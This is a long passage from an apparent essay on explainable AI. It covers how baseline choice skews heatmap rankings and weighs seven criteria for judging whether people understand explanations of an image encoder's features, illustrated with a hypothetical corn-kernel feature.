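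*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of baseline matters. It compared more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet-50 classifier, using over 2,000 images and 11 baselines. Under Deletion, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline, so someone could make a preferred method look better by choosing a baseline that favours it. The rankings were also unstable for a vision transformer.

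They also proved that the problem arises in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results. Suppose one pixel has x = 0.9 and w = 1, and another has x = 0.2 and w = 3. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by x · w, which is 0.9 for the first pixel and 0.6 for the second. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by half of *w* on average, which is 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The first pixel is more important with zeros and the second with noise, because the two baselines measure different properties of the same model. In their proof, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion are optimal with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal with noise.

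Insertion gave a more stable ranking, but this was because its score depends largely on how the model handles images unlike anything it saw in training. On average, 80% of the score came from such images, because Insertion starts from an image that consists entirely of the baseline. Most of Deletion's score came from fairly normal images.

A good baseline should remove information without making the image look strange, but Picard and colleagues found that the existing baselines that removed information better also made images look stranger. Filling the gaps with realistic content does not solve this. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator will replace the snow with more snow, so the information stays in the picture. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate baseline for each model, using a synthetic image that brings the activations just before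 the final layer as close to zero as possible. This baseline balanced the two aims better than the others, but it relies on feature visualization, and they acknowledge that the computation may not find the best image.

The choice of what to put in place of hidden parts of an image also affects heatmaps for encoders, because RISE and RELAX both work by hiding parts. It can even affect results from experiments with people, such as the clicking scores that Colin and colleagues calculated from RISE heatmaps.

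## What should count as having understood an explanation?

Every test so far, whether a person or a language model takes it, depends on some standard of understanding. A person who can pick the right photograph, click on the right spot or write a usable description may be unable to do the other two. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and this affects which of these tests should count.

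### The feeling and the real thing

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanation tools should give people objective understanding, and that a "purely subjective sense of explanation" is not enough. In his account, one sign of objective understanding is being able to answer what-if questions. Someone who has heard on television that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is warming, but they don't understand why if they can't say what would happen to temperatures after an eruption as large as Krakatoa's. Similarly, someone who has read that a feature responds to corn may not understand the feature. We could test their understanding by asking how they expect it to respond to corn with blue kernels.

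The feeling of understanding is a poor substitute for such answers. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts a psychology study in which Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how bicycles and zippers work until they have to explain them in detail. It also recounts a computer science study in which Chromik and colleagues found that users of an explanation tool felt they understood a model but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. Pictures may make this worse. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos warn that a vivid graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not it is faithful, and they advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

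In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) say that something explains an aspect of a system to a group only if processing it makes a typical member of that group understand that aspect. Thinking that one understands does not count. Their example is a car's navigation system that leaves the freeway because of an accident ahead. The log of traffic messages contains this information, but it explains the route only to an engineer, so a driver needs a symbol on the map. By this definition, a heatmap is not an explanation if its viewers understand nothing more after seeing it.

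The best objection is that nobody can observe objective understanding directly. A tester sees only answers, and right answers can have other causes. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives the example of a student who passes an exam by memorising a textbook and then fails on related problems. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a subject as being able to answer questions about it satisfactorily. But it concedes that most subjects have too many questions to ask them all, so a test can only sample them. A person who is right 90% of the time still has about a 4% chance of answering 30 random questions without a mistake.

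This objection limits what a single test can establish, but it doesn't make the feeling of understanding good evidence of understanding. We can catch a student who memorised the old questions by asking new ones, but not by asking how well they understand. In the clicking study, participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model whose features they located least accurately.

### Does understanding require a true explanation?

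Many philosophers say that understanding why something happened requires a true explanation. Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a man believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man has an explanation and finds it convincing, but he doesn't understand why his house burned down.

Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, yet it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. Páez borrows a phrase from Catherine Elgin, who calls a model "true enough" if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. A subway map gets the distances between stations wrong, which makes the network easier to understand, but it still has to show the right lines and interchanges.

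In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto co-written by Páez, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) list three positions on whether an explanation must be true to give understanding: only true explanations can, explanations containing some false information can, and even distorted accounts can. They find no consensus on which position suits AI. The philosopher Henk de Regt's view is close to the most permissive of these. According to the notes for the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, his account of understanding requires neither truth nor subjective awareness, and he has begun exploring whether a benchmark could measure degrees of understanding.

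Almost all explanation tools simplify, so it matters whether a simplified explanation can give understanding. A sparse autoencoder reproduces only part of each vector, and a one-sentence label omits most of what a feature does. Critics call the output of some explanation methods mere rationalisation. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* replies that simplified explanation models can work as idealised models do in science.

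However, the comparison with science has a weakness. Someone who reads the label "corn" does not know where it stops being right, whereas engineers know where Newtonian physics stops working and passengers know that a subway map distorts distances. Páez requires the limits of a simplified model to be made clear and admits that such models can give false assurance.

A simplification can also become an error like the homeowner's without any visible sign. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which a program translates from English into Spanish, where "doctor" needs a masculine or feminine article. In the program's training texts, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. One neuron makes the program choose the masculine article. It may respond to doctors, in which case the program infers sex from profession,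 or to men, in which case the program need not be biased. Both readings predict the neuron's activity perfectly on the training texts, so telling them apart requires sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors. Similarly, as long as every grid of bumps in the collection is a corn cob, the collection cannot show whether "corn" is the right label.

Experiments with encoders can partly avoid the philosophical dispute, because people's predictions can be checked against the encoder's own activations. People who rely on a harmless simplification will predict well, while those who rely on one that names the wrong cause will fail if the test includes images where only one of the wrong cause and the right cause is present.

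### Understanding the recipe or the result

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone can meaningfully understand a trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand that code. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

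Their argument depends on compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, despite centuries of instruction books. Image recognition is probably more like Go, because so much of the world consists of particulars that no rule generates. For example, people had to learn separately that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Researchers have shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, but they can't easily get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still far too many for a person to grasp.

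Part of this argument relies on how understanding feels to practitioners, which is weak evidence, for the reasons given above. But Lillicrap and Kording also have an objective reason to prefer the code, because people who know how a network learns can change the learning procedure and build other networks that work.

The most serious objection is that knowing the code helps answer different questions from knowing the encoder's features. Someone who can recite DINOv3's training procedure can predict some effects of changing it, but can't say whether the finished encoder has a feature for grids of bumps, or which photographs would activate that feature. A person may also understand one feature without compressing the whole network. The argument does weaken the hope of understanding an encoder completely by reading a dictionary of 32,000 features, because a list that long is hardly a compression.

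Lillicrap and Kording concede that there may be a compact intermediate language for describing trained networks, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms. They doubt that this analogy carries over to brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells are not. Crook and Kästner are more hopeful in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, which discusses networks as models of the brain. They accept that networks are hard to understand but deny that scientists must fundamentally trade understanding for predictive power.

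What a person wants to understand also matters. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that a network's complexity does not limit how much people can learn from it about the world. An eye doctor might use the network that recognises sex from retinal photographs to learn about retinas, and still know little about the network. The criteria below are for understanding the encoder itself.

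### Stating a claim that could be wrong

Leavitt and Morcos recommend above all that researchers state and test falsifiable hypotheses, ones that some possible result would refute. As an example, they rewrite a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to a feature, step by step, until the hypothesis is strong. The right-hand column applies the same steps to the invented bump feature.

| Strength | Hypothesis about selective neurons | Hypothesis about the bump feature |
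|---|---|---|
| Very weak | They are the foundation of how networks function. | It is central to how the encoder handles texture. |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons. | If the encoder represents bumps, some feature should be active on them. |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy. | If the feature responds to bumps, flattening them should lower its activation. |
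| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing those should do more damage. | Flattening the kernels should lower the activation, and painting them blue should not. If the feature responds to corn instead, it should stay inactive on toy bricks. |

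No result could refute the very weak version, because it leaves "foundation" and "central" undefined. The weak version makes a prediction, but finding a selective neuron gives little evidence about whether the network needs it. The strong version includes a rival hypothesis and a result that would favour that rival.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks depend on neurons that respond to particular classes of image, as many researchers had assumed after finding such neurons. Removing one from a trained network can't show whether networks need them, because the rest of the network learned to work with that neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty for class-selective neurons. The networks still worked with few of these neurons, and some became more accurate.

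Lee and colleagues add that claims about a model's insides should be reproducible and predictive. They note that many interventions on features do not meet this standard, because changing one feature affects several behaviours or has different effects on similar inputs.

Making a falsifiable claim is not enough to show that a person understands, because a claim can be precise enough to test and still be false.

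### Seven criteria side by side

The experiments and arguments so far suggest seven possible tests of whether a person has understood an explanation, each based on something the person must be able to do. Someone could pass any one of them without understanding the explanation.

| Criterion | Proponent | Test | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting responses to new images | Borowski and colleagues | Choose which of two new photographs activates a unit more | Rule out the wrong photograph by its subject |
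| Recognising further members of a group | Laina and colleagues | See ten images from a cluster and pick a new member | Know the general topic, if the wrong option is on another topic |
| Describing the group for someone else | Laina and colleagues | Another person picks the member from the description alone | Repeat a label that someone else wrote |
| Locating the feature | Colin and colleagues | Click where the feature is active on a new photograph | Click on the main object out of habit |
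| Foreseeing the effect of an intervention | Zimmermann and colleagues, and Páez for what-if questions | Choose which of two partly covered copies activates a unit more | Choose the copy that shows more of the main object |
| Stating a refutable claim | Leavitt and Morcos | Name in advance a result that would prove the claim wrong | State a precise claim that is false |
| Doing a task better | Moshkovitz and colleagues | Compare people's performance with and without the explanation | Follow a hint that happens to contain the solution |

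Success at a task, the standard in the last row, does not by itself show understanding, though it looks like the most practical standard. *Axe the X in XAI* (Páez, 2024) comes close to it by defining understanding a system as success in using it and in drawing correct inferences from it. Bohlender and Köhl describe the problem with counting successful use as understanding. An engineer who receives a finished bug fix can repair the program without understanding the bug. Requiring correct inferences excludes this engineer, who could not infer where else the bug would cause trouble.

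### Which criteria are necessary?

Knowing what a feature responds to seems to require being able to predict its responses. If people who have seen an explanation predict them no better than people who haven't, they may have learned something from it, but they haven't learned what the feature responds to. Recognising members of a cluster and locating a feature in an image are forms of the same ability. Which form makes sense to test depends on what is being explained. For example, nobody could point to the fine brightness pattern in the detector of computer-generated faces, however well they understood it.

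When two properties nearly always occur together, as corn and bumps do, a person must be able to predict how the encoder responds to images with only one of them, as well as to ordinary photographs. An experimenter can test this with edited images or natural photographs. Natural photographs are safer where they exist, because an edit may introduce something else that the encoder responds to.

A person can understand a feature without being able to describe it. Páez follows the philosopher Peter Lipton here. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards without being able to put it into words. A birdwatcher who reliably picks out the images that activate a feature may also have no name for what they share. The person does need to describe what they know when they have to pass it on.

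Someone who sorts 100 new photographs has made 100 refutable predictions, even if they never state a hypothesis. Researchers who publish an interpretation do need to state their hypothesis so that other people can check it.

Doing a task better is not necessary either. The radiologist in the earlier example read the heatmap correctly but had no use for it.

### Which would be sufficient together?

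No single row of the table is sufficient, but a combination could be. People might accurately predict how strongly a feature responds to new images from its whole range of activation, and to images on which the most plausible rival hypotheses disagree. If they also did much better on both than a control group without the explanation, the shortcuts in the table would not explain the result. Elimination works mainly with extreme images, and habits such as clicking on the main object would help the control group equally.

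Páez would probably still object. He distinguishes functional understanding, which is knowing how outputs vary with inputs, from understanding the parts and how they work together. A person can know that an alarm clock rings at the set time without knowing about the circuit that closes to make it ring. Páez thinks functional understanding is not enough, partly because patterns in past data may not hold in future data. In his view, people who try different inputs and watch the results only collect weakly supported generalisations.

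This is a good objection if the question is why the encoder has the feature, or whether the feature would survive retraining. Prediction tests provide no evidence about either. If the question is only what the feature responds to, the person wants to know how its activation varies with the image, and prediction tests miss little of that. Páez's worry about future data is then a reason to use more varied test images. To test a claim about what the feature does for another program, the person must also predict how that program's output will change when someone removes the feature.

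### Why the purpose matters

The required accuracy varies even more than the kind of test. Someone using a feature to find pictures of corn in an archive can tolerate a few toy bricks among the results, but someone who must guarantee that a sorting machine will never mistake packaging for food can't tolerate such errors. Longo and colleagues suggest that functional understanding may be enough for most users in many cases, which is plausible for the archive but doubtful for the sorting machine.

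Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, published in November 2026, turn this dependence into a method. They define understanding as a "sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject" that supports reasoning and revision. What counts as sufficient depends on the person, the subject and the purpose, but what is true does not. They distinguish four purposes:

- working out what one wants to pursue
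- acting effectively, for example by finding and repairing a fault
- taking part in collective decisions and holding people to account
- understanding something for its own sake

The designers of each system should write an "understanding requirement". It specifies the purpose, who should understand what and how deeply, what help they may use, what would count as evidence of understanding, how much time and money is available, and who should revise the requirement and when.

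For the crop-counting program in the earlier example, the requirement might be that the maintainer understands which objects the program mistakes for corn well enough to repair it. The maintainer would have one day and could use the encoder and a collection of photographs. As evidence, they would have to predict which of 40 new photographs the program will get wrong and say what change would correct the errors. The head of the project would review the requirement whenever the encoder changes.

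Zhu and colleagues warn that answering correctly, feeling confident or finding an explanation clear doesn't prove that a person understands it. Even someone who can repeat back what they have learned may not understand it fully. Understanding an explanation can also include knowing what it leaves open. In one of their examples, two accounts of why a battery material degrades fit all the records. If a further experiment isn't worth running, the scientists may aim only to understand both accounts and why the evidence doesn't show which is right.

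### A checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues start from the research literature. Their checklist for papers on explanation methods has five points:

1. The paper defines precisely what it wants to explain, and to whom.
2. Some experiment could refute its main claim.
3. It tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model, and does not treat a convincing picture as proof.
4. It describes a concrete use, which a phrase such as "helps trust" does not.
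5. It tests the method with people in the intended setting, or at least with a score that researchers have validated for that task.

They consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but rarely sufficient. An explanation may correctly state that a model would have decided differently if the person were younger, but this doesn't help someone looking for something to change, because people can't change their age. They also want experiments to measure whether explanations help people do a task better, rather than whether people find them plausible or satisfying. The vote in which 13 people chose their favourite heatmaps would not meet this standard, because it measured preference.

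Moshkovitz and colleagues say that existing papers have met each of the five points, though perhaps none has met them all. The clicking study shows how much the checklist favours practical use. The study has a precise definition, a claim that could have failed and a second heatmap method as a check, and it tested hundreds of people. But it names no concrete use or intended setting, so it would miss the fourth point and at best half meet the fifth. Since Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research that aims only to understand networks, the checklist offers little guidance on the experiments that most directly measure people's understanding of encoders.

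### What neither proposal covers

The checklist is for grading papers, and a paper can meet every point without showing what any individual reader of the explanation has understood. Zhu and colleagues start from the person, but leave the choice of evidence to whoever writes the requirement. Their evaluation consists of two hypothetical cases that they analysed themselves, without measuring anyone's understanding.

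Neither proposal specifies which images a test should use. This is a serious omission for encoders, because the choice between extreme and moderate images can decide whether people seem to understand a unit. Neither sets a baseline for people who have seen no explanation, or provides a way to tell whether someone failed because the explanation was wrong or because they misread it. Giving the same explanation to many people could separate these causes. If they all make the same wrong prediction, the explanation is more likely to be at fault, and if their errors differ, they are probably reading it differently or guessing.

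### One feature, one person, seven criteria

The bump feature can show how an explanation may meet some criteria and fail others. As before, its activation is 8 to 10 for corn cobs, 5 for toy bricks and 4 for bubble wrap. Suppose its activation is only 1 for a heap of loose corn kernels, which form no grid, and that 95% of the photographs that clearly activate it show corn cobs.

Nora, a hypothetical developer, studies the nine photographs that activate a feature most strongly. All of them show corn cobs, and the heatmaps correctly mark the kernels. She concludes that the feature responds to corn kernels.

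| Criterion | Question | Nora's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | A corn cob or a beach? | The cob | Right |
| Predicting | Toy bricks or loose kernels? | The kernels | Wrong |
| Recognising members | Which of two random photographs belongs to the group? | The cob if there is one, otherwise a guess | Right in 97.5% of trials |
| Describing | What do the members have in common? | "Corn kernels" | A reader also scores 97.5% |
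| Locating | Where is it active on a new cob? | On the kernels | Right |
| Locating | Where is it active on a table with toy bricks and a bowl of loose kernels? | On the bowl | Wrong |
| Foreseeing an intervention | What happens if an editor flattens the kernels but keeps their colour? | It stays at 9 | Wrong, it falls to 1 |
| Refutable claim | What would prove you wrong? | An activation above 1 without any corn | A proper claim, which toy bricks refute |
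| Doing a task | Find the corn in an archive | She ranks the photographs by the feature | Much faster than by hand |
| Doing a task | Which packaging will activate the feature? | None | Wrong, bubble wrap will |

She scores 97.5% because she is right on the 95% of trials with a cob and guesses on the other 5%, getting half of those right. A researcher who tested her only on random photographs would conclude that she understands the feature almost perfectly. She makes mistakes only when a photograph shows corn without bumps or bumps without corn, and such photographs are too rare in the collection to lower her average much.

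"Corn kernels" is true enough for searching the archive, but for predicting the effect of packaging it is as wrong as the homeowner's belief in vandals. Nora's evidence and state of mind are nevertheless the same for both uses.

Her colleague Omar, also invented, looks at the same nine photographs. He says the feature could respond to corn, the colour yellow or rows of bumps, and that the photographs don't show which. He can only guess when asked to choose between toy bricks and loose kernels, so he does little better than Nora. But he has understood the explanation better than she has, because he knows what it leaves open, and he is more likely to ask for a photograph of a toy brick. None of the seven criteria gives him credit for this. A test could measure it by asking people how sure they are of each answer and comparing their confidence with how often they are right.
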